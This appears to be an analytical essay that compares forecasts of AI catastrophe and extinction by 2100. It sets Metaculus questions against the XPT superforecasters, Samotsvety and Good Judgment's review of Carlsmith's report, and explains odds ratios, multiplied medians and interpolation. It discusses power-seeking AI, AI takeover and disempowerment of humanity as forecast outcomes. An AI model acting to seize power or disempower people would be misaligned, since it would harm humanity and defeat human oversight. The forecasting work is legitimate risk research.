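Tamay (2018) began the site's Ragnarök series by asking users, in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, for the chance of a fall that large within any five-year period. Further questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* assume such a catastrophe and cover its possible causes, with one each for AI, nuclear war, engineered organisms, nanotechnology and several others. In the AI question, users forecast whether the catastrophe will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". In another, open since January 2019, they forecast whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will cut the population by 95% or more.

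The XPT's threshold was a fall of more than 10%, and Metaculus's is a fall of at least 10%, which makes no practical difference. Metaculus's phrase "failure-mode" might matter, because an AI that works perfectly while helping terrorists design a pathogen has not failed in the ordinary sense. XPT participants counted such cases. If Metaculus users exclude them, they are forecasting a slightly narrower event, and the true gap between them and the superforecasters is slightly larger than the difference between their forecasts.

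None of these questions gives the probability of an AI catastrophe directly. It takes a multiplication, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(AI near-extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(fall reaches 95% | AI catastrophe)

The first two terms alone give the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2025, the community predictions for the three questions included 35%, 27% and 22%:

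35% × 27% ≈ 9.5% for an AI catastrophe

9.5% × 22% ≈ 2.1% for near-extinction from AI

The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% probability, so the odds ratio is about 4.8. The XPT had no question about a 95% fall in population, so the 2.1% for near-extinction has no exact counterpart there.

There is reason to doubt the last term, because the community earlier put it at 45%, and before that at 68%. With the other two terms unchanged, those estimates would put the probability of near-extinction at 4.3% and 6.4%, respectively.

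### Changes in the community's answers

These values need careful dating because archived copies of a Metaculus question often carry the date they were saved, which can be months after the forecasts. The number of forecasters rarely falls, so it is a better guide to the order of the copies, and the news headlines beside a question narrow down the month.

Tamay's Metaculus question on whether an AI catastrophe would reach 95% stood at 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters. The forecast fell to 57% at 230 forecasters, 45% at 241, and 22% by August 2025. In late October, with 304 forecasters, it had risen to 30%.

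Four newcomers could not move an ordinary median of 226 people this much. But the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, and existing users can revise their answers. Opinion was also badly split. When 241 people had answered, the range shown beside the 45% ran from 13% to 86%. A group that divided has few people near the middle, so the median jumps when a handful change sides. The mean fell only from 60% to 55.5% between the first two readings.

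The table groups answers from roughly the same dates. Metaculus has newer values, from mid-2026, for two of the three questions. The value for the third, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, is from late 2025.

| When | Catastrophe from any cause | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe | Fall reaches 95% | AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 11.1% | 68% | 7.5% |
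| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 9.8% | 22% | 2.2% |
| Late October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 9.5% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Mid-2026 | 35% | 25% | 8.8% | 30% | 2.6% |

The implied probability of near-extinction fell by more than two thirds in ten months, but nearly all of the fall came from one question that about 300 people have answered, and it does not show that forecasters learned anything about AI. The implied probability of catastrophe has fallen only a little, because users now attribute a smaller share of catastrophes to AI while their forecast for catastrophe in general has stayed near a third. Arepo, Grilo and colleagues recorded that general forecast as 36% in notes on Metaculus's figures for 4 March 2024.

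### The Metaculus Prediction

All of these are community predictions. The Metaculus Prediction, weighted by track record and corrected for calibration, is much lower on the same questions. On open questions, only users who had reached a certain level and paid in the site's own currency could see the Metaculus Prediction, which is probably one reason outsiders so often quote the community figure.

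Tamay (2021) published the Metaculus Prediction's results for the whole series in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, and later replaced them with newer ones. The superforecasters' medians are in the bottom row for comparison.

| Forecast | AI catastrophe | Odds ratio to superforecasters | AI near-extinction | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Prediction, original version | 3.99% | 1.9 | 1.88% | 4.18% |
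| Metaculus Prediction, June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.5 | 1.56% | 1.87% |
| Metaculus Prediction, September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.0 | 3.39% | 2.86% |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | 2.13% | 1 | Not asked | 4% |

Hadshar compares the XPT's forecasts with Metaculus figures of 3.99% and 1.9%. These are the figures Tamay first published, in a post dated 10 February 2021, with 1.88% rounded to 1.9%. So although FRI's comparison appeared after the tournament, its Metaculus figures were almost certainly more than a year older than the tournament. By June 2022 both forecasts had fallen, and by September 2023 both had roughly doubled.

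Astral Codex Ten's figures for AI catastrophe, 6% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, are about 2 and 2.4 times the Metaculus Prediction at roughly the same dates. They most likely come from the community prediction, which averages Metaculus users' forecasts in a different way. At about the time the Metaculus Prediction implied a 3.66% chance of near-extinction from all causes together, community predictions on the same questions implied 12.16%. The odds ratio between the two is 3.6, which is larger than the ratio between the Metaculus Prediction and the superforecasters in any row of the table.

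Hadshar's 1.9% appears in a table of extinction forecasts whose heading defines extinction as a population below 5,000. Only a note explains that Metaculus's threshold was a 95% fall, which would leave about 400 million survivors. The odds implied by the 1.9% are about 5 times the superforecasters' odds for extinction, but some of that gap comes from the difference in thresholds.

The original Metaculus figure for nuclear war was almost the same as the superforecasters', 4.18% against 4%, but by June 2022 it had dropped to less than half of theirs. So at the start of the tournament, Metaculus's better forecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, while the superforecasters soon concluded that nuclear war was nearly twice as likely to do so. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to go on to kill nearly everyone. In every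 version of the Metaculus figures, about half of AI catastrophes reach the 95% threshold, compared with between 2% and 7% of nuclear ones.

Metaculus forecasters with better track records gave lower forecasts, as did the XPT's best reciprocal scorers. This is only weak evidence for the low numbers, because Samotsvety's members also have excellent records on short-run questions, yet they forecast 25%.

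### Where the community and the superforecasters part

The superforecasters' 9.05% for a catastrophe from any cause makes it possible to break their AI forecast into the same steps as Metaculus's.

| Step | Superforecasters, October 2022 | Metaculus community, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 35% |
| Share of catastrophes caused by AI | 24% | 27% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 9.5% |
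| Share of AI catastrophes that reach the higher threshold | 18% (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 22% (95% fall) |
| Result | 0.38% | 2.1% |

The two groups attribute nearly the same share of catastrophes to AI. The difference in the top row accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between 2.13% and 9.5% on a logarithmic scale. In 2025, Metaculus users gave AI catastrophe a higher probability mainly because they thought catastrophes in general were more likely, and only slightly because they attributed a larger share of them to AI.

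This comparison uses medians from three years apart, and the superforecasters' shares are ratios of separate answers. The result also depends on the year. With the values from October 2024, when the community attributed 37% of catastrophes to AI, the top row accounts for a little under three quarters of the gap. Even so, a good part of the apparent disagreement about AI seems to be a disagreement about how dangerous the century is. Some of it may not be a real disagreement, because Metaculus users have little to gain from thinking carefully about 2100.

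The second-to-last row is also odd because the superforecasters' share for killing all but 5,000 people is close to the community's share for killing 95%, even though the first outcome is far harder to bring about. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the superforecasters thought AI catastrophes less likely than the Metaculus community did, but more lethal when they happen. That conclusion would not follow if the community's 68% from 2024 were used instead.

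### The question about 5,000 survivors

The closer match for extinction is a question that uses the XPT's threshold and deadline. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is unconditional, so its forecast can be compared with the XPT's without multiplying probabilities. The question opened on 11 August 2024, and in October 2025 the community prediction was 2%, from 76 forecasters. The odds implied by that prediction are 5.4 times those implied by the superforecasters' 0.38%.

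Only a few people's forecasts went into that 2%. At an earlier point, when 44 people had answered, the Metaculus median was 1%, and that one-point difference would halve the odds ratio with the superforecasters to 2.6. The mean of the same 44 answers was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

Metaculus's busiest question about extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers extinction from any cause and has drawn some 1,800 forecasters. The community prediction has been as low as 0.3%, and Arepo, Grilo and colleagues recorded 2% in March 2024. In October 2025 it was 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 with the 5,000-person threshold.

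The two Metaculus answers contradict each other, because AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together, AI included. A population of 3,000 would count as extinction for lbiii's question but not for jzima's. That difference could explain the gap between 1% and 2% only if such an outcome were as likely as complete extinction, which hardly anybody can believe.

There is a third way to get an estimate. Another Metaculus question is whether extinction will follow within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100. That is almost exactly the 95% threshold in the Ragnarök series, and 44 forecasters put the chance at 22%. (It is a coincidence that this equals the August 2025 answer to the 95% question.) Multiplying once more:

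2.1% × 22% ≈ 0.46%

This figure is nearly the same as the superforecasters'. It may well be too low, because the 22% covers every cause. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, whereas an AI that had deliberately killed 95% of humanity could go on to kill the rest. The figure also includes some extinctions that would come after 2100, which biases it upward.

| Basis for the Metaculus estimate | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Odds ratio to superforecasters' 0.38% |
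|---|---|---|
| Question about 5,000 survivors, 76 forecasters | 2% | 5.4 |
| Same question, 44 forecasters | 1% | 2.6 |
| Extinction from any cause, about 1,800 forecasters | At most 1% | At most 2.6 |
| Ragnarök questions, then extinction after a 95% fall | 0.46% | 1.2 |

Metaculus users give extinction from AI either roughly the same probability as the superforecasters do or five times that probability, depending on the question.

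### Why the answers do not fit together

Forecasters don't have to answer both extinction questions, and those who seek out the one about AI killing almost everyone are probably more worried about AI than the 1,800 who answered the general one. Each median can then accurately summarize its own group's forecasts, and the two medians can contradict each other even if no individual forecaster holds contradictory views.

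A forecaster can consistently give near-extinction 3.5% and extinction 0.5%, though critics have treated the low figure for extinction and the much higher one for near-extinction as contradictory. The forecaster only needs to believe that about one near-extinction in seven would end in extinction, which is a reasonable view and not far from the 22% above.

Multiplying medians causes trouble even when the same people answer every question. Suppose that three forecasters answer the first two Ragnarök questions as follows:

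| Forecaster | Catastrophe from any cause | AI is the cause | Their own probability of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who thinks only AI could do it | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| B, who mostly fears nuclear war | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| C, who fears many things | 60% | 27% | 16.2% |
| Median | 35% | 27% | 4% |

The medians of the two questions are 35% and 27%, as on Metaculus in 2025, and their product is 9.5%. None of the three hypothetical forecasters believes that number, and the median of their own probabilities is 4%. With real forecasters, the product could instead be too low, and there is no way to tell without their individual answers. The community's 9.5% is best treated as a rough figure, and the 2.1% as rougher still because it requires one more multiplication.

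The questions about causes raise a similar problem. At one point, the forecasts for the seven causes added up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for bioengineering, 21% for other risks, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. If only one catastrophe counts, they should add up to 100%, and scaling them down would reduce AI's share to 26%. With a 35% chance of catastrophe, that would lower the forecast for AI catastrophe from 11.9% to 9%.

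But the century could contain more than one catastrophe, for example a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. If the causes are independent, the seven answers imply a 38% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 35% that users gave. On that reading, most of the excess over 100% is not an error. Either way, the correction is small compared with the differences between the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction.

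### The closest match

The Metaculus Prediction of June 2022, 3.06%, is the best figure to compare with the XPT's catastrophe forecasts. It has the same deadline, nearly the same death toll and no condition, and it dates from the month the tournament began. It also weights people by track record, which is closer to how FRI recruited superforecasters than counting every user equally. FRI's own choice of 3.99% has the right definition but is too old, and the community's 9.5% is three years too late.

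No extinction figure is as good a match. The 2% forecast matches the XPT's wording exactly, but it dates from three years after the tournament, and a far larger group of users gave only 1% to extinction from every cause. The Metaculus Prediction for near-extinction in June 2022, 1.56%, matches the XPT's date and gives a rough upper limit for extinction, since nearly any path to fewer than 5,000 people would involve a 95% fall in population. It limits the odds ratio to about 4.2. If 22% of near-extinction cases ended in extinction, the extinction forecast would be 0.34%, slightly below the superforecasters'.

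In mid-2022, Metaculus's odds of catastrophe were about 1.5 times the superforecasters', and question wording can explain very little of that difference. Samotsvety's 25% a few months later was for a different event, but if half of the AI takeovers it forecast killed a tenth of humanity, its forecast for catastrophe would be 12.5%, or 4.5 times the odds given by the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus's most accurate users were then much closer to the superforecasters than to Samotsvety.

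## Time horizons

Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both cover the period to 2100, so the deadline explains none of the gap between them. But some of the best evidence on whether the two groups really disagree concerns earlier deadlines. Samotsvety's members discussed AI takeover by 2070, and in 2024 the group published forecasts for the next ten years. Nobody asked the XPT's participants about 2034 or 2070, so comparing the groups on those dates requires estimating what the participants would have answered.

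### How the risk builds up

XPT participants forecast AI catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each answer is a cumulative probability, so the forecast for 2100 includes any risk before 2050. Subtracting the earlier figure from the later one gives the risk in the years between. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports, with nuclear catastrophe for comparison.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
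|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |

The superforecasters saw almost no danger from AI this decade. Their probability of catastrophe rises by 0.72 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or 0.036 points a year, and by 1.40 points between 2050 and 2100, or 0.028 points a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe therefore jumps after 2030 and falls slightly after 2050, while the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising, from about 0.0015 points before 2050 to 0.007 points afterward. About a third of the century's catastrophe risk comes before 2050, but only 8% of its extinction risk.

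Taken at face value, these medians imply that the superforecasters expected later AI catastrophes to be deadlier. Their probability of extinction is about one twenty-fourth of their probability of catastrophe up to 2050, and a quarter of it for the following fifty years. Delay may explain part of the difference, since a catastrophe in 2049 could lead to extinction in 2055. But the difference also fits the arguments about whether AI could kill nearly everyone, which depended on how powerful AI would have become by the time of the catastrophe.

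The growth in catastrophe risk after 2050 roughly follows the superforecasters' expectations about AGI. One XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster put the probability at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and a little over 74% by 2100, though only about thirty superforecasters answered. Between 2050 and 2100, the probability of AGI grows 3.6 times and that of catastrophe 2.9 times. The probability of extinction grows almost 13 times, so the arrival of AGI cannot be the only reason extinction risk increases.

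The superforecasters expected nuclear risk to be much steadier over time than AI risk. They thought nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. Any comparison of the two risks therefore needs to specify a date.

Disagreement within the tournament also varies with the time horizon. Karger and colleagues found that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction widens over longer horizons in percentage points, but the ratio of their odds falls from 200 by 2030 to 37 by 2050 and 8 by 2100.

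### Estimating the missing dates

Interpolation means estimating a value between two known ones. Let F(a) and F(b) be the cumulative probabilities at two dates a and b, and let w be the fraction of the time from a to b that has passed by the date of interest. For 2070, which is 20 years into the 50 between 2050 and 2100, w is 0.4. Linear interpolation adds the same amount of probability every year:

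F = F(a) + w × (F(b) − F(a))

Geometric interpolation instead makes the cumulative probability grow by the same percentage every year:

F = F(a) × (F(b) ÷ F(a))^w

For extinction by 2070, the linear method gives 0.03% + 0.4 × 0.35% = 0.17%. The geometric method gives 0.03% × (0.38 ÷ 0.03)^0.4, or about 0.08%. The geometric method always gives the lower answer because it places more of the risk near the end of the period.

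| Superforecasters' estimated medians | Geometric | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2034 | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| AI catastrophe by 2070 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| AI extinction by 2070 | 0.08% | 0.17% |

The choice of method barely changes the estimate for catastrophe by 2070, but it changes the estimate for extinction by a factor of two. The 2034 estimate depends heavily on the method, because the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe rises 73-fold between 2030 and 2050 and nobody knows how they would have spread that rise across those years.

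Assuming a constant yearly risk from 2022 to 2100 would be a mistake. A constant risk that adds up to 2.13% by 2100 implies a 0.2% chance of catastrophe by 2030, about twenty times the superforecasters' estimate.

The true answer could also lie outside the range between the two methods. In a separate project that Carlsmith (2023) describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a group of superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Estimating the 2070 figure from the other two gives 26% with the geometric method and 35% with the linear one, both below the group's actual 40%. If the XPT's superforecasters also expected the risk to arrive early, their figures for 2070 would be somewhat higher than those in the table. They could not be higher than the 2100 figures of 2.13% and 0.38%, because a cumulative probability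 never falls.

Comparing forecasts with different deadlines can understate or exaggerate a disagreement. Hadshar's table of extinction forecasts puts Carlsmith's original 5%, which runs to 2070, in the same row as the superforecasters' 0.38%, which runs to 2100. The odds ratio between these two is 14. Using the superforecasters' estimated figure for 2070 raises it to between 31 and 64, although Carlsmith's outcome is also broader than extinction. The mismatch has the opposite effect for the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. His odds are 29 times the superforecasters' for 2100. Extending their trend by twenty years would lower the ratio to 21 with the linear method and about 10 with the geometric one, but this extrapolation is riskier than interpolating a figure for 2070.

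### Two groups assess Carlsmith's report

A comparison at 2070 is worth making because Samotsvety and a group of superforecasters both studied Carlsmith's report, which estimates the risk up to that year. The only Samotsvety figures for disempowerment by 2070 come from Lifland's book review, in which he wrote that almost all members put the risk at 5% or more and many at 10% or more. These figures are lower limits based on his impression of the group, and Samotsvety's later published survey asked about takeover only by 2100. If the risk behind Samotsvety's 25% for 2100 accumulated evenly from 2022, the risk by 2070 would be about 15%.

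The superforecasters worked for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The FTX Future Fund started the review in 2022, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding after FTX collapsed. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, independently reviewed the report and gave a probability for each of its six premises, assuming the previous ones were true. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters joined in. A final round of updates followed in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

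| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters alone, Sept 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
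| This grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, asked directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS-AI would be feasible by 2070, that people would have reasons to build it, and that alignment would be difficult. Multiplying their final medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. If AI does that much damage, Carlsmith puts the chance that it will go on to disempower humanity at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%. This gap accounts for most of the tenfold difference between his 5.4% for disempowerment and their 0.5%.

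The last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, and he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Samotsvety's figure is for disempowerment, so it doesn't depend on this premise, and the comparison should stop at the fifth.

The superforecasters' probability of disempowerment is somewhat uncertain because their answers are inconsistent. Their six final medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly for the probability of the whole chain. If that 1% is right, and 40% of disempowerments would be existential catastrophes, then the probability of disempowerment is 2.5%. The table shows the odds ratio between Samotsvety and the superforecasters for both figures.

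| Samotsvety's probability of disempowerment by 2070 | If the superforecasters' is 0.5% | If the superforecasters' is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (almost all members gave at least this) | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10% (many gave at least this) | 22 | 4.3 |
| 15% (the 25% for 2100, spread evenly) | 35 | 6.9 |

Samotsvety's odds are at least double the superforecasters' in every cell, even though both groups had studied the same document and were forecasting the same event by the same year. The ratios are all well below 87, so the mismatch between takeover and extinction probably explains a good part of the headline gap.

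The individual answers, given in the same month that Samotsvety published its forecasts, point the same way. Multiplying each superforecaster's answers to the first five premises gives at least 5% for only two of the twenty who answered all five. When asked directly about all six premises together, five of the 21 gave at least 5%, and another gave both 20% and roughly zero. Almost everyone in Samotsvety was above 5%. The superforecasters' direct answers varied, though, from practically zero to 15%.

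It seems unlikely that the XPT's slow discussions and long list of questions made its superforecasters so sceptical. One objection to the XPT's low forecasts is that participants never engaged with the case for AI risk. A commenter under Carlsmith's post who took part in the tournament says that their subgroup barely argued and that people assume much more effort went into the estimates than really did. This objection has less force against Good Judgment's reviewers, who also arrived at low numbers, because most of them wrote up their reasoning about a long report on this one subject. Their final range for disempowerment by 2070, 0.5% to 2.5%, includes the 1.1% to 1.3% estimated from the XPT for catastrophe by the same year. However, the two outcomes are different, and some people may have taken part in both projects.

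The report's structure could have lowered both groups' estimates. With a chain of six premises, people can multiply several middling probabilities into a misleadingly small one, a danger sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, or may avoid probabilities near 100%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that the report treats safety as avoiding a catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may systematically lower the estimates of Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers.

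Good Judgment asked about this problem in its survey, and the medians give mixed evidence. In the final round, the superforecasters' direct answer was five times the product of their probabilities for the premises, as expected if the objection is right. When they worked alone, the direct answer was 0.3% and the product was 0.9%, so multiplying made the risk look larger. In any case, the product of medians from different questions need not equal the median direct answer. The fallacy could not explain why the two groups differ if it affected both equally, but Samotsvety's members may have corrected for it more, since one of them had written the objection.

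Carlsmith did not change his mind much. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-run questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. But he says that if higher numbers from superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones must count at least somewhat against his view. The same reasoning applies to Samotsvety's forecast.

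### A million deaths within ten years

In October 2024, Samotsvety published a forecast with a much shorter horizon. Seven members estimated the chance that each of sixteen dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. The forecast for AI was 10%, behind war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%. The post lists only six individual answers for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%.

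The 10% is for a million deaths within one year, or about one in 8,000 people worldwide. The XPT's threshold for catastrophe is a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million deaths, within five years. The superforecasters' estimated probability of that by 2034 is 0.02% to 0.15%. The odds ratio between the two forecasts is between 72 and 471, but much of that gap could come from the different thresholds rather than from disagreement about the risk.

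Samotsvety's question also covers more than AI takeover. A single event can count in several categories, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and the war. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years and, if it arrived, a 70% chance that AI would kill a million people in a year, including through wars fought with AI. Without superintelligence, the forecaster put that chance at 20%. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, the highest of the six answers. Of those 40 percentage points, 12 come from futures without superintelligence.

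Comparing the two forecasts requires an assumption about how much rarer larger disasters are. A power law is a common rough model for the sizes of events such as earthquakes and wars. Under this model, the probability of at least D deaths is proportional to D^(−k), where a larger k means that big disasters are rarer relative to small ones. Raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million deaths then divides the probability by 800^k. The following figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured k for AI disasters.

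| Exponent k | Implied chance of 800 million deaths by 2034 | Odds ratio to the superforecasters' 0.15% (linear) | Odds ratio to their 0.02% (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every such disaster kills at least 800 million) | 10% | 72 | 471 |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 12 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 0.35% | 2.3 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0.07% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.0125% | 0.08 | 0.5 |

Samotsvety's 10% becomes 0.35% with an exponent k of 0.5 and 0.0125% with k of 1, and the superforecasters' whole estimated range lies between those two values. The two groups agree exactly if k is about 0.6 to 0.9, but disagree more than they do about 2100 if k is close to zero. The forecast alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Samotsvety and the superforecasters disagree about the next decade.

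A power law may also fit this risk poorly. Deaths from misuse and from wars fought with AI might roughly follow one, but a violent takeover could kill most of humanity at once, with few intermediate death tolls. If only one in ten of the disasters in Samotsvety's 10% forecast were of this kind, the chance of an XPT catastrophe by 2034 would be at least 1%, and the odds would be 6 to 43 times the superforecasters'.

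Extending the forecast to 2100 is no easier. A 10% risk per decade is about 1.05% a year, which would give a total of 55% by 2100 if the rate stayed constant. No member of Samotsvety proposed a constant rate, and it would make little sense for a danger that depends on a technology still being developed.

A comment by one of the forecasters allows a rough comparison without any assumption about severity. The forecaster started from Metaculus, which they described as giving a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of the catastrophes happening by 2035, or about 2.5% by that year. The odds implied by the 5% are only 2.4 times the superforecasters' odds for 2100. For 2035, the ratio is 13 if the superforecasters' figures are interpolated linearly and nearly 90 if they are interpolated geometrically. Two groups can evidently be close about the whole century and far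 apart about the next ten years, although the forecasts are two years apart and a brief comment is weak evidence.

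## Forecasts conditional on advanced AI

Forecasters who agree about how dangerous AGI would be can still give very different forecasts for 2100 if they disagree about when it will arrive. A conditional forecast removes this source of disagreement because forecasters assume that AGI has arrived by a given date and estimate only what happens next. Samotsvety made such a forecast in September 2022, and the XPT's superforecasters made one a few months later. Both groups assumed AGI by 2070 and used almost the same definition of it.

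### Splitting the risk in two

The overall probability of a disaster is the sum of two products:

P(disaster) = P(AGI) × P(disaster | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(disaster | no AGI)

If "AGI" here means AGI by 2070, the second product is not zero, because AGI might arrive in 2085 and cause a disaster before 2100, or people might cause one with weaker AI.

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI. FRI asked participants such questions in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, with no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. Hadshar reports the medians for 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts, alongside the same people's tournament forecasts. In the survey, transformative AI (TAI) means that world GDP in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

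| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 9.1 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The median forecast was 0.225% among superforecasters who took the survey and 0.38% among all superforecasters in the tournament. Only about ten skipped the survey, so the median is not very firm. The choice of baseline also affects how much AGI seems to raise the risk. FRI's tournament report compares the conditional 1% with the 0.38%, which makes it 2.6 times as high, while Hadshar compares it with the 0.225%, which makes it 4.4 times as high. Hadshar's comparison is better because the same people gave both answers.

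The superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13%. Putting the numbers into the formula gives:

0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × x

Solving for x, the risk without AGI by 2070, gives about 0.11%. On this reading, AGI by 2070 would make extinction about nine times as likely, and futures with AGI by then account for a little over half of the superforecasters' total risk.

This result is less reliable than it looks because, as with Metaculus's Ragnarök questions, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. Here it could easily be too low. Suppose that three forecasters put AGI by 2070 at 5%, 13% and 80%, and disaster in that case at 10%, 0.1% and 1%. The medians are 13% and 1%, as in the survey, which multiply to 0.13%. But the forecasters' own products are 0.5%, 0.013% and 0.8%, so the median forecaster sees almost four times as much risk as the multiplied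 medians imply. Such an error is plausible here because the superforecasters disagreed widely about AGI. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, even though the median was 13%.

### The closest conditional match

Samotsvety's comparable forecast is a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070. It combines individual forecasts ranging from 4% to 98%. The combined forecast was 23% among the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined.

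Samotsvety's odds are about 61 times the superforecasters' odds of extinction by 2100, and about 20 times their odds of extinction by 2200. The questions still differ in three ways.

- The superforecasters were forecasting extinction. Samotsvety's outcome also includes permanent loss of control and other lasting disasters that leave people alive.
- FRI's survey asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause, while Samotsvety counted only catastrophes from AI.
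- Samotsvety's question had no end date for the catastrophe.

The second mismatch cannot help explain the gap, because any superforecasters who included nuclear war or pandemics in their 1% would have given a lower figure for AI alone. The 1% may not even measure AI risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100, without assuming AGI, was also 1%, so read literally, the two figures imply that AGI by 2070 would not change the risk of extinction. But most respondents probably had AI in mind, since they had just read the condition about AGI, and Hadshar labels their answers as forecasts of AI extinction.

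The missing end date matters a good deal because the superforecasters' forecast triples when they get another century. If their risk continued after 2200 at the same rate per century, it would reach about 18% by the year 3000, and Samotsvety's odds would be only 2.9 times theirs. But most of the risk behind Samotsvety's 38% probably falls in this century. Its members gave AGI by 2100 a 73% chance, and 73% × 38% is about 28%, close to their 25% for a misaligned takeover by 2100. Dividing the 25% by the 73% suggests a risk by 2100 of about 34% given AGI. The odds ratio to the superforecasters' 1% is then 52, so the ratio of 20 , if anything, understates how much the groups disagree.

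The largest unknown is what share of existential catastrophes would be extinctions. If the superforecasters, at 3%, and Samotsvety, at 38%, held the same beliefs, at most 3/38 (about 8%) of existential catastrophes from AI could be extinctions. With the superforecasters' 2100 figure, the limit is 2.6%. The limit for the unconditional forecasts was 1.5%, so matching the condition and lengthening the horizon makes agreement easier to imagine. Agreement still requires more than nine in ten of these catastrophes to leave survivors nearly two centuries from now. The table shows how much of the gap remains if the share of extinctions is higher.

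| Share of existential catastrophes that are extinctions | Samotsvety's implied probability of extinction | Odds ratio to 1% by 2100 | Odds ratio to 3% by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 9.5% | 10 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 19% | 23 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 28.5% | 39 | 13 |
| 100% | 38% | 61 | 20 |

Samotsvety can also be compared with another group of superforecasters without this guess. In May 2023, superforecasters who had reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment estimated that, if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. This is very nearly the definition of an existential catastrophe, although it leaves out misuse. Samotsvety's odds are 9.6 times theirs.

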